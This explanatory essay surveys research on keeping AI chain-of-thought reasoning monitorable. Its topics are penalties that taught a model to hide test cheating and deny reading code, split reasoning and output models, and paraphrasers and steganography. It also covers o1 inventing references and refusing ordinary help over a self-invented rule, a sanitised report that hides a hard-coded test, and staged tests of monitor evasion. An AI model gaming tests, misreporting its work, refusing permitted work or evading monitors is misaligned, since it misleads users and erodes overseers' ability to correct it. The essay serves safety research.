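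The program kept its answer in a variable called GROUND_TRUTH, and the researchers penalized the phrase "ground truth" in the outputs. The phrase almost vanished from the reasoning, but the model passed as often as before. In a sample of the later reasoning, the model wrote that the verifier was expecting the answer 22. A careful reader could still tell from this that the model had looked at the answer, so here the penalty mainly changed the model's wording.

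The researchers then replaced the word penalty with a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which scored whether the explanations mentioned reading the checking program. This had a larger effect. Early in training, the model openly mentioned the stored answer in its reasoning. Later, it attempted the puzzle again in its reasoning and did not mention the program. In most of its attempts, it also claimed that it couldn't see the code, although it read the code in the same turn. The researchers did not see such claims without the penalty.

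### Separate models on the same tasks

lukemarks and colleagues repeated the word-penalty experiments with one copy of the model writing the reasoning and another writing the output. On the detector task, the word sometimes stayed in the reasoning, but the results varied greatly between runs. On the terminal task, "ground truth" appeared more often than it had with a single penalized model in 5 of 10 runs. The researchers called the detector results "some positive evidence" for the split.

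With a single model, the phrase was almost absent from the reasoning, so its return in half the runs probably wasn't chance. But separate weights should help most when the penalty targets one word, because a single model can use the last-layer shortcut that Tomek Korbak described. The judge penalty would better test whether cheating stays visible in the reasoning when the models are split, but the published comparisons of split and single models don't include it.

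The researchers took the five unsuccessful runs as some evidence of conditional spillover, which the combined reward still allowed. Random variation between runs could also explain part of the result. Repeating the runs with the penalty removed from the reasoning model's update would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Objections to the July 2025 experiments

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said the findings had many caveats. The hack was easy and needed little or no reasoning. Training on a single task lets a model learn narrow habits that might not appear in more varied training. The researchers had rigged the puzzle so that only cheating earned the reward, and had designed the penalty to cause concealment. Shah considered this penalty about as close as one can get to penalizing the reasoning without looking at it, since the judge never saw the commands.

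lukemarks and colleagues agreed with these caveats. The first of them matters most for hidden encodings, because a model that doesn't need to write out a hack can simply stop mentioning it. A commenter suggested a puzzle with several detectors whose results feed into a final one, so that a small model probably couldn't solve it without writing. An output penalty on such a task would show whether the reasoning stays readable, turns into a code, or gets worse at solving the puzzle.

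Shah also doubted that the results were very worrying. The judge's penalty on the reasoning fell from about 0.32 to 0.13, while the pass rate fell from 93.8% to 82.6%. He suggested that rewards that encourage concealment might be uncompetitive, or that the penalty might have reduced the cheating itself.

The rigged puzzle helps answer the second suggestion because an honest count never passes. Apart from lucky guesses, every pass involves cheating, so a pass rate of 82.6% means the model was still cheating in most episodes. lukemarks also reported a run of 40,000 episodes, compared with 10,000 in the others, in which the pass rate was 87% and the judge's penalty on the reasoning fell to 0.05. The model in that run was cheating nearly as often as an unpenalized one and hardly mentioned it. This is evidence against the idea that concealment reduces performance too much to persist, though one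 run can't establish that the loss in performance always shrinks with more training.

The falling score may also overstate how much the model stopped admitting to reading the code. The judge's instructions reserved the worst score for a model that was undoubtedly reading the code and "doing no legitimate reasoning", so a model could reduce its penalty by adding a genuine attempt at the puzzle, even if it still admitted to reading the code. In the sample reasoning, the model both adds an attempt at the puzzle and stops mentioning the stored answer.

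Shah asked whether the researchers had needed many attempts to get the effect, which would have been reassuring. They said no; "detector" and "ground truth" were the first words they penalized. They did try a few prompts for the judge, but only until the penalty on the output behaved reasonably.

### Rewards without a penalty

Reasoning can also become less informative when nothing penalizes either text. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks that could be hacked:

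- In a programming task, the reward depended on two tests that the model could see, so it could write code that handled only those two cases.
- In a mathematics task, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer, and a prompt hinted at this.
- In a translation task, the model had to express a theorem in the formal language Lean. The reward checked only that the result compiled, so a trivial statement would do.

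Another 7-billion-parameter model acted as a monitor, reading the prompt and the reasoning to judge whether the model being trained was hacking. On the mathematics and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply when the models were trained on the task reward alone. The models wrote what looked like real attempts, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an output that exploited the flaw. When the researchers also rewarded the models for satisfying the monitor, its accuracy fell further on all three tasks. On the programming task, the model hacked less for about 400 training steps, then learned to fool the monitor and went back to hacking.

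A likely explanation is that the hacks needed no working out. Writing a negative number earns the reward whatever the reasoning contains, so training doesn't push the model to keep its reasoning and output connected. Feedback spillover isn't the cause, since the task reward contained no penalty that could spread. As with other faulty task rewards, using separate reasoning and output models wouldn't help, because the output model could learn to write the negative number by itself.

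The reasoning also remained easy to read, and GPT-5.4-mini scored its legibility at 3.9 or higher out of 4 in every condition. But under the task reward alone, its score for how completely the reasoning explained the answer was only 0.8 on the programming task and 1.0 on the Lean task, and a paraphraser can't restore what the reasoning leaves out.

Anwar and colleagues instead rewarded the model for reasoning that helps to predict its own output. For each prompt x, the model makes 16 attempts. If an attempt has reasoning z and output y, its score is

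log π(y | x, z) − log( average of π(y | x, zₖ) over the 16 attempts )

If the model is equally likely to write a negative number after any of the 16 pieces of reasoning, the two terms cancel and the score is 0. If an output has a probability of 0.6 after its own reasoning and 0.15 on average, the score is ln 4, or about 1.4. The researchers divide the score by the output's length, scale and cap it, and add it to the reward.

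With this extra reward, the programming model gradually stopped hacking and the mathematics model never started, even though both were also under pressure to satisfy the monitor. On the Lean task, hacking became less common but continued. A model could exploit the method by copying its answer into its reasoning. In a test on GPT-OSS-120B, the share of reasoning that contained the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 55.1% when the prompt explained that predictable answers would score well. The average score rose only slightly, which suggests that copying helped little, and explicit attempts to game the grader were rare. These tests used single models, so they don't show how the method would work with separate reasoning and output models.

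### Whether larger models behave the same way

Korbak expected spillover to decrease as models get larger and receive more reasoning training, which may teach them to treat reasoning and output differently. The experiments by lukemarks and colleagues had used only Qwen3-4B.

Some indirect evidence supports him. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* covers a study in which researchers told more than 13 frontier models to follow a rule while reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without the word "chromosome". The models' success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, and most were below 10%. When the rule applied to the final output, they succeeded 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks reduced control over the reasoning more than tenfold. Larger open models had somewhat more control than smaller ones.

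Models evidently treat reasoning and output differently, but following an instruction differs from changing gradually under a reward. Qwen3-4B didn't need to be good at avoiding "ground truth" on request, because training could reinforce whichever attempts happened to leave it out. The study therefore gives a reason to expect less spillover in larger models, but it didn't measure that spillover.

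According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning at current frontier scales does not appear to degrade monitorability meaningfully. This finding covers real training runs, so it is better evidence than toy experiments of how much damage has already occurred. But it is an average over many tasks. On some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, the chains of thought got shorter during training and monitorability fell. The toy experiments had the same conditions, since the models could hack without much thought.

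### What developers do now

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that cover only reinforcement learning. They recommend that automated graders not be able to see a model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI presents the guidelines as current best practices that it expects to revise. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls the full version a good aspirational list.

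Hiding the reasoning from graders prevents a direct penalty on it, but not feedback spillover. In the single-model experiments by lukemarks and colleagues, neither the word filter nor the judge saw any reasoning during training, but the reasoning changed anyway. A system with separate reasoning and output models would also control which model learns from the penalty, if the penalty were removed from the reasoning model's update. It would still need graders that can't see the reasoning.

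OpenAI's guidelines also recommend tuning graders to penalize models that try to exploit their training environments. Such a penalty should depend on what the model did, because a penalty based on what the model admits would create the same incentive as the judge in the terminal task.

Keeping reasoning away from graders is also difficult in practice. Anthropic had found an error in Claude Opus 4.6's training before the separate, larger one in Claude Mythos Preview's training was discovered. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after finding the earlier error.

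Developers can also measure the results directly. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. Repeated measurements could reveal a gradual loss of openness from any cause, but they wouldn't distinguish spillover from a faulty task reward. That month OpenAI also gave Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, access to training data and checkpoints. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers and whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Apollo plans to publish two reports, which could provide outside evidence about OpenAI's training incentives.

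### What a split system costs

A split system must store two sets of weights, which doubles the memory needed for weights if the models are the same size. Fully training both models also requires memory for each one's gradients and optimiser state. A smaller output model reduces these memory requirements.

The models also can't share stored activations, so the output model has to process the prompt and the reasoning from the beginning. In the earlier worked example, 20,000 reasoning tokens cost 20,000 units and took 200 seconds to write. An output model of the same size would need 4,000 units and 2 seconds to read them, which adds 20% to the cost and 1% to the time. A model at a tenth of the price would add 2% to the cost. A split adds much less delay than a paraphraser, which has to write the reasoning a second time.

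An agent switches between the reasoning and output models repeatedly. If both models keep their stored activations between turns, each reads only the new text. But if the software discards the output model's activations after each of ten equal turns, that model has to reread the earlier turns every time. It then reads 110,000 tokens in total, as in the paraphraser example, which takes 22,000 units, more than the reasoning does.

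In the July 2025 experiments, with two models of the same size and no optimisation, training on the terminal task with the judge penalty took 30% longer for the same number of episodes. The researchers expected a smaller output model and better software to reduce this slowdown. The figure comes from a 4-billion-parameter model on short puzzles, and the slowdown for a large agent could be quite different.

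They gave no corresponding figure for answers lost because the output model couldn't follow the reasoning. The 11-point drop in the pass rate doesn't measure this, since it came from adding the judge penalty to a single model. The terminal task would also be a poor test, because the output model only has to put a number into a command. A better test would be to train a single model and a split system without any output penalty, then compare how many long proofs or large programming tasks each solves. Repeating it with smaller output models would show how much memory and computing a developer could save before accuracy fell.

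Companies that use another model to summarize the reasoning for users already have that model read all of it, so they may already be paying part of the cost of a separate output model. One commenter on the research note hoped that such companies might have the summarizing model write the answer too. They would have to train it for that job, and it would have to be good enough that users didn't get worse answers.

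## Output models that conceal misbehaviour from users

Splitting a system into a reasoning model and an output model may keep misbehaviour visible in the reasoning but still leave users badly informed. If the output model is rewarded more when people like its outputs, training favours outputs that omit or soften whatever people dislike, including the reasoning model's account of a shortcut. The proposal allows this because overseers can check the reasoning instead, though users usually can't.

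### A special-cased test

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a function that calculates postage, and six tests have to pass. An ordinary fix takes care of five. The sixth test expects a price of 41.50 for a parcel of 3.2 kilograms sent to Norway. The reasoning model writes:

> I can't work out the overseas surcharge. The failing test only checks a 3.2 kg parcel to Norway, so I can return 41.50 for exactly that input. Other overseas parcels will still get the wrong price, but no test covers them.

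The agent adds a line of code that does this, and all six tests pass. A faithful report to the user would be:

> Five tests pass because of a real fix. The sixth passes only because I hard-coded its answer. I couldn't work out the overseas surcharge, so other overseas parcels will still get the wrong price.

A sanitised report might be:

> All six tests now pass, including the overseas case that was failing. I added handling for the parcel in that test. Pricing for other destinations could be refined further.

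The sanitised report leaves out the hard-coding and presents a known fault as an optional improvement. It contains no outright lie, so a grader who looked only for false statements would probably accept it. A paraphraser between the two models would not prevent this, because the output model would drop the admission after the paraphraser had passed it on.

Suppose users approve of 55% of faithful reports like this one and 85% of sanitised ones. The output model earns 0.30 points more, on average, by sanitising. Training will favour sanitising whether or not the model has anything like an intention to deceive. A user who discovers the wrong prices a month later may regret the good rating, but the developer will already have trained on it.

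A grader that tested the function on other overseas parcels would remove the reward for the shortcut itself. That is the better fix where such a check is available, but many tasks don't have one.

### Why the proposal accepts concealment

A single model trained with the same approval score would also have an incentive to write a sanitised report, so separating the reasoning and output models doesn't create that incentive. If the developer keeps the approval score out of the reasoning model's reward, the separation confines the pressure to look good to the output model, which overseers don't rely on for the truth.

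Daniel Kokotajlo proposed splitting the reasoning model from the output model. According to Abram Demski on LessWrong, Kokotajlo anticipates that the reasoning model will plot openly to deceive and the output model will dishonestly conceal the plot. Another commenter understood Kokotajlo to expect at least some censoring or mild deception from the output model.

The person who asked for the postage function relies on the output, even if overseers do not. Reasoning that reveals the misbehaviour helps that person only if someone reads it and then either corrects the function or warns them.

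### Demski's objections and the replies

Demski doubts that the reasoning model would stay free of deception while the output model learned to deceive. Training rewards thoughts that help a deceptive output model, even though nobody trains the chain of thought itself to be deceptive. In the postage case, a useful thought might be that the customer will probably check only whether the tests pass. He imagines a developer who trains the two models together, discards the output model and then tries to align the reasoning model. This alignment training might remove some of the reasoning about deception and leave the rest hidden, because the model has already developed the internal structure that such reasoning needs.

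One reply in the discussion is that the output model can be too weak to scheme alone. One participant expected it to be "quite dumb" and suggested that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might be capable enough for the role. A weak output model would need the reasoning model to plan any clever deception, and the plan would then appear in text that overseers can read. If the output model could scheme cleverly without written reasoning, the reasoning model could presumably do so too, and reading the chain of thought would be a poor safeguard whether or not the two models were separate.

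Demski answers that the two models together still make a clever schemer. A developer who trains the pair further, or uses it to supervise later systems, faces the same difficulties as with a single deceptive model. Using the models separately doesn't fully avoid the problem, since each may have learned its part of a deceptive strategy.

The reply works better against elaborate plots than against simple omissions like the one in the postage report, because leaving out a sentence takes no planning and even a weak model could learn to do it. Keeping approval out of the reasoning model's reward weakens Demski's objection, because thoughts about pleasing the customer are then rewarded only if they also improve the task score. That could still happen if the task's grader is easy to impress.

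Demski also agrees with Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, that deception is hard to remove once a system has learned it. Training works less well on a system that hides its faults, because the developer rewards and penalises the wrong things. Demski thinks there may be a "basin of attraction" for corrigibility, meaning that a system which accepts correction tends to become easier to correct, and he thinks deception takes a system out of that basin. Language models already help build their successors, for instance as coding assistants, so he worries that a little deception could grow over generations. He would prefer developers to stay well away from deception throughout training.

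However, an overseer can detect a mismatch between honest reasoning and a dishonest answer, a point Demski himself made, apparently earlier in the discussion. An overseer who compares the reasoning about the Norway parcel with the sanitised report can see what the report omits. If a single model had learned to omit the shortcut from both texts, comparing them would not reveal it.

Detecting deception doesn't remove it, and the proposal rules out the obvious remedy of penalising the reasoning that reveals it. Demski instead suggests running the split system on many examples, keeping only the honest ones, and training a new system on them from the same starting model. This could work if the filter is good, but any deception it misses would go into the new system's training data, and several rounds of filtering could favour reasoning that merely looks honest.

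Demski's remaining objection is that the developer may not act on what it learns from the reasoning. A company that has promised not to train on the reasoning can still read it, and could throw away a deceptive model. Demski thinks the company is more likely to make excuses, because large AI companies have a strong financial incentive to do little about worrying results. He compares the original proposal to a canary in a coal mine, which is useful only if the miners leave when it dies.

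He was harsher about a variant that deliberately trains for deception. He compared looking for deception afterwards to rigging a coin to land on heads and then checking that it had. He softened this criticism when someone explained that only the output model, which has separate weights, would get this training, so the reasoning could still give early warning of deception. He then asked what would happen to the deceptive output model in the end.

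The reply to the worry about unused evidence is that a lie detector that only sometimes works is better than none. Demski gives the example of a child's diary. If the child has no reason to think a parent reads it, the diary may reveal some deceptions the parent would otherwise have missed, though the child might also write nothing of interest.

That is a good reason to preserve the evidence, but a company may still not act on it. Companies can act without training on the reasoning. OpenAI's staff, for instance, patched the bugs that its coding model had exploited. But patching a bug is easy and improves the product. Delaying a profitable release because the model's reports leave things out would be a much harder decision.

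Demski concludes that the split is "great as a science experiment" because it provides useful evidence, but it doesn't make much sense to him as a safety method for deployment. He was thinking of a scaled-up version, and didn't find o1's level of deception hugely concerning in itself. He also said, with very low confidence, that it was right to discourage other companies from following OpenAI in keeping safety training away from the chain of thought. OpenAI's later experiment counts against that suggestion, because the model learned to hide its cheating when its reasoning was penalised. His doubts about deployment are more persuasive, at least while only the company that profits from the system can read the reasoning.

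### Deception in o1's reasoning

OpenAI's o1 is an early example of a reasoning model whose developers could compare frank reasoning with a less frank answer. It was a single model, so this mismatch can arise even without separate reasoning and output models. OpenAI's system card for o1-preview (2024) describes a rough deception monitor, a prompted GPT-4o that read both the chain of thought and the final output. It looked for cases where the model knowingly gave a user false information, or left out something important in a way that could create a false belief.

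OpenAI ran the monitor on answers to about 100,000 synthetic prompts. In one flagged case, a user who had been discussing brownie recipes asked for more references. According to the model's reasoning, it could not retrieve real web addresses and should therefore "format plausible ones". The answer listed a dozen nonexistent references, with links and descriptions, and didn't mention the limitation. A grader that couldn't open links might well rate that answer above an honest refusal.

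In another case, the model had to find a word that fitted six clues. In its reasoning, it favoured "Magic", considered "Battle" and "Hope", and suggested telling the user that someone would need to verify the answer. The model was not plotting anything, but the output left out this warning and presented "Magic" as the word that fitted all the clues.

Three months later, OpenAI (2024) published another set of results with the full version of o1. The categories changed, so some rows have only one figure.

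| What the monitor flagged | o1-preview, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All flagged responses | 811 (0.79%) | 180 (0.17%) |
| Invented information, with signs that the model knew | 389 (0.38%) | 43 (0.04%) |
| Invented information, apparently by mistake | 183 (0.18%) | |
| Information withheld because of an invented policy | | 91 (0.09%) |
| Overconfident answers | 18 (0.02%) | |
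| Other, mostly harmless | 221 (0.22%) | 46 (0.04%) |

When a model refuses a request because of a policy it invented, its answer can leave out that reason. In one example, a user asked for help with a study plan for a university application. The model reasoned that institutions warn against using AI to cheat and decided that writing the plan would be a kind of academic doping. It answered only that it couldn't help, so the user had no way to learn that it had made up the rule behind its refusal.

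OpenAI reported no case in which either model purposely deceived a user for any reason other than to satisfy the request. That is mildly reassuring, but approval training would strengthen the motive to satisfy requests. The fall from 0.79% to 0.17% could mean that the later model was more honest or that its reasoning revealed less, and we can't tell which from the counts.

The true rate for o1-preview could also be higher than the rate in the table. The monitor was 92% accurate on a small internal set of deceptive and honest examples. If most of its errors on that set had been false alarms, and it had behaved the same way on the larger set, it would have flagged far more than 0.79% of responses. The errors were therefore more likely to be missed deceptions, unless the examples in the small set were unusually hard.

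### Summaries in place of the raw reasoning

ChatGPT users didn't see the text that the monitor read. With o1-preview, they saw the answer and a summary of the chain of thought. A separate model, which OpenAI had trained not to produce disallowed content, wrote the summary, and the full o1 launched with the same summariser. OpenAI's staff could read the raw reasoning. OpenAI later suggested this arrangement to companies that want to show users acceptable reasoning.

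OpenAI's published checks covered what the summariser might add. On prompts designed to test refusals, the company found that 0.06% of completions had disallowed content in the summary but not in the answer. It also looked for improperly copied training data and found none. Neither check would detect that a summary had left out an admission. In the postage case, a summary such as "Investigated overseas pricing and resolved the remaining test" would pass both.

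Nobody seems to have published a study of what these product summaries omit. The nearest evidence is about whether a reader can predict that an answer is correct. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation by Algaba and colleagues in which how much summaries and full reasoning helped varied substantially with the strength of the reader and whether the reader could see the prompt. A summary that is good enough for one reader may therefore be of little use to another, but this doesn't show how often summaries omit evidence of misbehaviour.

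Researchers could measure that with an open-weight model, whose raw reasoning anyone can read. They would collect cases in which the reasoning admits to a shortcut, have another model summarise them under instructions like those in a commercial product, and count how many summaries keep the admission. Only the companies have the raw text needed to make this comparison for the products themselves.

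Demski wrote that if other companies hide the chain of thought as OpenAI did, splitting the reasoning and output models won't let users check whether a particular answer is deceptive, but it will let the company find out whether its model is deceptive in general.

### Comparing the reasoning with the output

A developer could automatically check every answer before it reaches the user. The o1 monitor did something similar with finished answers. A more specific check would have a model list the facts from the reasoning and action log that the user needs to know, then look for each one in the output. For the postage function, the list might have three entries: the sixth test has a hard-coded answer, the agent never found the surcharge rule, and other overseas prices are wrong. The faithful report contains all three and the sanitised one contains none, although a lenient checker might accept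 "could be refined further" as a version of the last.

If the checker finds an omission, the system can add a warning, ask the output model for another draft, or send the case to a person. Having people review every flagged case would be expensive. At o1-preview's flagging rate, a service that gave a million answers a day would have about 7,900 flagged, and more than a quarter of those would probably be harmless.

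The reasoning can also mislead the checker. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) describes cases in which a monitor correctly judged that an answer broke a set of written principles when it saw only the answer, but accepted it after reading the model's rationalisation. Running the check both with and without the reasoning, and flagging an answer if either check finds a violation, would catch such cases but raise more false alarms.

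Comparing the reasoning with the output reveals nothing if the reasoning never mentions the shortcut. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* also cites MonitorBench, a set of monitoring tests by Wang and colleagues, where monitorability was lower when a planted hint mainly affected the final response than when an added condition shaped the intermediate reasoning. With separate models, something that influences only the output model may leave no trace in the reasoning. The checker could still notice that the output doesn't follow from the reasoning, but would have to guess why.

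### Penalising omissions in the output model only

A developer could also use the comparison during training. Let m be the number of important facts that the checker finds missing from the output, and λ the penalty for each. The two models would then have different rewards:

reasoning model: r_task

output model: r_task − p_out − λ · m

As before, r_task is the task score and p_out is the output penalty. The term λ · m must stay out of the reasoning model's reward. If the reasoning model never wrote about the hard-coded test, the output model would have nothing to omit and m would be 0. Training would then reward the reasoning model for leaving such misbehaviour out of the one text that overseers rely on.

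The penalty has to outweigh what the output model gains by sanitising. If a sanitised report leaves out k facts and the checker notices each omission with probability q, honesty pays when

λ · q · k > the gain in approval

In the postage case, the gain is 0.30 and k is 3. λ has to be more than 0.20 if the checker detects half the omissions, and more than 1 if it detects a tenth. With λ above 1, the checker's mistakes would start to dominate the reward.

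This arrangement partly addresses Demski's complaint that the proposal never uses the reasoning to train deception away. It uses the reasoning to train the output model, where concealment is expected under the proposal, but it doesn't remove deceptive plans from the reasoning model. No published experiment seems to have tried this arrangement.

The developer would also have to specify which omissions are acceptable. An output model should be free to leave out false starts, rude remarks, or instructions for making a weapon. If the checker penalized these omissions, users would get long reports full of trivial or harmful material. The output model could also learn wording that passes the checker but tells the user little, for example by mentioning "a fixed expected value" near the end of a long technical list. Having the checker assess what an ordinary reader would believe after reading the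 report should help.

Giving a grader access to the reasoning is risky, because a single software error could apply the omission penalty to the reasoning model instead of the output model. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 recommend that automated graders not see a model's reasoning. Freezing the reasoning model before training the output model would prevent a misdirected penalty from changing it. The same method could train a summariser, which, like the output model, doesn't write the reasoning.

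### Giving auditors the raw text

An automatic checker belongs to the company, so it doesn't answer Demski's question about what the company will do with bad news. Outside auditors have less reason to make excuses, as long as the company can't choose what they see or stop them from reporting it. To find a mismatch, they would need to see the raw reasoning from before any paraphrase or summary, the agent's actions, and the text that reached the user.

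The raw text may be worth reading. Experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggest that the chain of thought may contain enough information for developers to monitor their models in practice (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, 2025).

How much auditors would have to read depends on how common the concealment is. If it occurs in a fraction p of answers, and the auditors recognise it whenever they see it, a random sample of n answers will contain at least one case with probability

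1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

o1-preview gave information it apparently knew to be invented in 0.38% of its answers, so a sample of 1,000 answers would include a case 98% of the time. At the full o1's rate of 0.04%, the same sample would include one only 33% of the time, and auditors would need about 7,500 answers for a 95% chance of finding one. They could reduce the work by concentrating on tasks with an obvious temptation to cheat, such as getting the last failing test to pass, or by having their own model read the answers first.

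Companies may resist giving auditors raw reasoning because it can contain customers' private information and could help competitors train their own models. Auditors could read the reasoning on the company's premises with names removed, but a filter that also tidied it up could hide the misbehaviour they are looking for. Wider access could also weaken the separation between the reasoning and output models. If a company expects outsiders to quote embarrassing passages, it has a new reason to train the reasoning model to avoid writing them, so auditors would need to check what that model's reward depends on as well as what it writes.

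## How the protections are combined and checked

A paraphraser and a split between the reasoning and output models address different failures, and some failures can occur even with both in place. In the table, "split" means that the two models have separate weights and that the reasoning model's reward leaves out the output penalty.

| Threat | Paraphraser | Split | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
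| Encodings in the wording | Removes many, but some survive | Does little unless the output model stays frozen | Mainly the paraphraser |
| Encodings in the meaning | Keeps them along with the meaning | A frozen output model can't learn the code, but the reasoning model can still read its own | Neither |
| Drift into private language | Lowers the reward if the paraphraser can't follow the text | Lowers the reward if a frozen output model can't follow it | Both, in part |
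| Spillover from output penalties | Can't restore what the reasoning leaves out | Keeps the penalty away from the reasoning model | The split |
| Direct training on the reasoning | May stop a code from working as a way around the penalty | Removes one motive for such training, but not its effects | Neither reliably |
| Computation that never reaches the text | No effect | No effect | Neither |

The effect of direct training depends on what the monitor penalizes. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Julian Schulz suggests that penalizing certain topics would push a model towards a private vocabulary for them, while penalizing anything suspicious or incomprehensible would push it towards innocent-looking text. A paraphraser might break either kind of code. But when a monitor penalized the reasoning of OpenAI's coding model, the model mostly stopped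 writing about its hacks, so a paraphraser would have had nothing to remove.

During reinforcement learning, developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which limits drift by keeping its language close to ordinary text. Schulz points out that this could make steganography more likely, because a model incurs no penalty for hiding a new meaning in ordinary wording. A paraphraser would protect against some of this steganography.

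Reasoning could also become hard to follow because its concepts are new to people. Schulz calls this alien reasoning and compares reading it to a layperson reading a proof in abstract mathematics. A frozen paraphraser would discourage it, as it discourages any reasoning too advanced for it to rewrite, and the developer would lose any benefit from the new concepts.

### How the paraphraser and the split interact

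In the *Roadmap*'s version of the three-part arrangement, the paraphraser writes several paraphrases of the reasoning, and the output model reads only one. This limits hidden messages from one model to the other, which matters most when the two train together.

Both models in that description learn from the quality of the answer. If quality includes how the answer looks, conditional spillover still favours discreet reasoning. A faithful paraphraser would not remove that advantage, because it would neither delete admissions from the reasoning nor add any.

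Suppose an agent analysing an experiment drops the measurements that contradict its hypothesis. Its reasoning model has learned not to state such things openly, so it writes that it will use the cleaner part of the data. The paraphraser changes this to "the more reliable measurements", and the output model reports a result based on reliable measurements. Both components have worked as intended, but the user still doesn't know that the agent discarded the contrary evidence.

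The paraphraser can also soften frank reasoning. If it turns "the runs that spoil the result" into "outlying runs", the output model has less to conceal and will probably get fewer penalties. This is another reason for the monitor to read the original reasoning.

The losses in performance also add up. If the paraphraser spoils 5% of good solutions and the output model misreads 5% of the rest, about 90% remain. A developer who introduced both protections at once wouldn't know which one to repair. To find out, the developer could compare four versions of the system: one with neither protection, one with only the paraphraser, one with only the separate output model, and one with both.

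### Schulz's roadmap for a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Schulz wrote in October 2025 that AI companies had mostly relied on their models being incapable of causing one. He proposed a way to continue once that stops being true, with two claims:

- The model can't carry out the dangerous task without its chain of thought.
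- If it uses its chain of thought for the task, a monitor will notice.

Each dangerous task, such as copying the model's own weights off the company's servers, needs its own safety argument. Any way of doing such a task that doesn't require readable reasoning needs a different kind of safety case.

Testing the first claim takes more than switching the reasoning off, because a model can reason in its answer instead. The tester therefore has to restrict the answer, for example to a single letter. The test can also underestimate the model, so Schulz recommends supplying meaningless filler tokens and fine-tuning the model on questions and answers with the reasoning removed. Fine-tuning may also expose a model that is failing on purpose, though he says this needs testing.

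For the second claim, the tester gives the model increasing help in evading the monitor, starting with a description of the monitor and a strategy for hiding from it. Later stages add a private space for planning, an automated search for better strategies, and reinforcement learning against the monitor. Models evade monitors after enough reinforcement learning, so the tester must decide how much help is relevant. For a widely deployed model, Schulz would allow everything a prompt can provide, because the model will eventually read papers about encoding.

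Schulz also suggests testing whether a model already knows how to encode its reasoning. The tester would train the model to encode its reasoning in one domain and then in another. If the first took 3,000 training steps and the second 500, the model probably acquired the skill during the first. If both took 500, it may have had the skill already. Nobody had tested whether encoded reasoning transfers between domains in this way when he proposed it.

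### Adding a paraphraser only at use

The two protections would mainly support the claim about monitoring. A paraphraser can also provide evidence for that claim if the developer trains the model without one and adds it at deployment, because the model then has no opportunity to learn during training which codes get past it.

If a model performs as well when its reasoning is paraphrased, it probably doesn't depend on any wording that this paraphraser destroys, at least on the tasks tested. The tests on two Claude models gave this kind of evidence for mathematics. Stable performance would be misleading if the tasks hardly needed written reasoning. A model that scores 85% without reasoning and 90% with it can lose only about 5 points when paraphrasing destroys a code. A strong paraphraser could also hide the loss by correcting the reasoning. And the model might use a code only for something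 the test leaves out, such as planning sabotage.

If performance falls, a broken code is only one possible cause. To isolate it, a developer could compare the model with an outside model of similar ability that doesn't know any code. Both would continue from the same original reasoning and from the same paraphrases, in the same format. Let A and A′ be the first model's accuracy with the original and the paraphrase, and B and B′ the outside model's. A rough estimate of the loss due to encoding is

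(A − A′) − (B − B′)

If the first model falls from 80% to 71% and the outside model falls from 70% to 64%, the estimate is 9 − 6, or 3 points. This estimate could still be wrong because the first model might depend more on its own habits of expressing doubt, which aren't a code.

The test also becomes less useful if the developer keeps using it to choose between models. A developer who discards every model that fails and trains another may end up with one whose hidden encoding happens to survive paraphrasing.

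### Training with one paraphraser and deploying another

The *Roadmap* keeps its other option, switching to a very different paraphraser at deployment, for cases where training without one does produce encoded reasoning.

If performance holds after the switch to a second paraphraser, either the model has no code that matters for the tested tasks or it has one that survives both paraphrasers, and the result can't show which. The test is least informative about codes carried by the meaning of the text, which both paraphrasers should preserve. Two paraphrasers from different companies may also reword things in similar ways if they were trained on similar text.

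If performance falls after the developer switches paraphrasers, the switch could have broken a hidden code. The model might also have got used to the first paraphraser's style, or the second paraphraser might be worse. The developer could check the last possibility by trying both paraphrasers on reasoning from a model trained with neither.

If the second paraphraser breaks the model's code, the system is safer but performs worse. Fine-tuning the model to work with that paraphraser might restore its performance, but could also teach it a code that survives that paraphraser too. The developer would then need a third paraphraser for the next test.

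### An experiment to compare protections

Schulz also proposes an experiment that could compare paraphrasers, splits and other methods, and he planned to pursue it himself. A model writes programs that must pass some tests it can see and others it can't. If its score on the visible tests keeps rising while its score on the hidden tests stalls, it is probably writing code for the visible cases only. A monitor reads the reasoning and lowers the reward when it detects a plan to do this. If this gap between the scores appears and the monitor detects nothing, the model has learned to cheat without revealing it to the monitor.

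The test measures, for each method, how quickly the model improves while it is still solving the problems honestly and how long training can continue before undetected cheating begins. Together, these measurements would show if a method delays cheating by slowing all learning. The cheating should be hard enough that the model needs to plan it in writing, unlike the hack in the July 2025 experiments.

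### What a developer would report

A developer who claims that either protection works should publish at least these measurements:

- Accuracy without reasoning, with the original reasoning, with the original in the paraphraser's format, and with the paraphrase. The first figure shows how much a broken code could cost, and the third isolates the effect of the format.
- Monitor detection rates before and after training, using the same monitor and reasoning of similar length. The report should include the share of misbehaviour that the monitor catches and the share of innocent cases that it clears. OpenAI combines the two in a score that is their product, so a monitor that flags everything scores 0.
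- Agreement between reasoning and output, meaning the share of important facts in the reasoning that the output states correctly. The developer should also give the output model reasoning from a different attempt. If the answer stays the same when the new reasoning points to another one, overseers are reading text that didn't determine it.
- What each model's reward depended on, and which text each grader could see.

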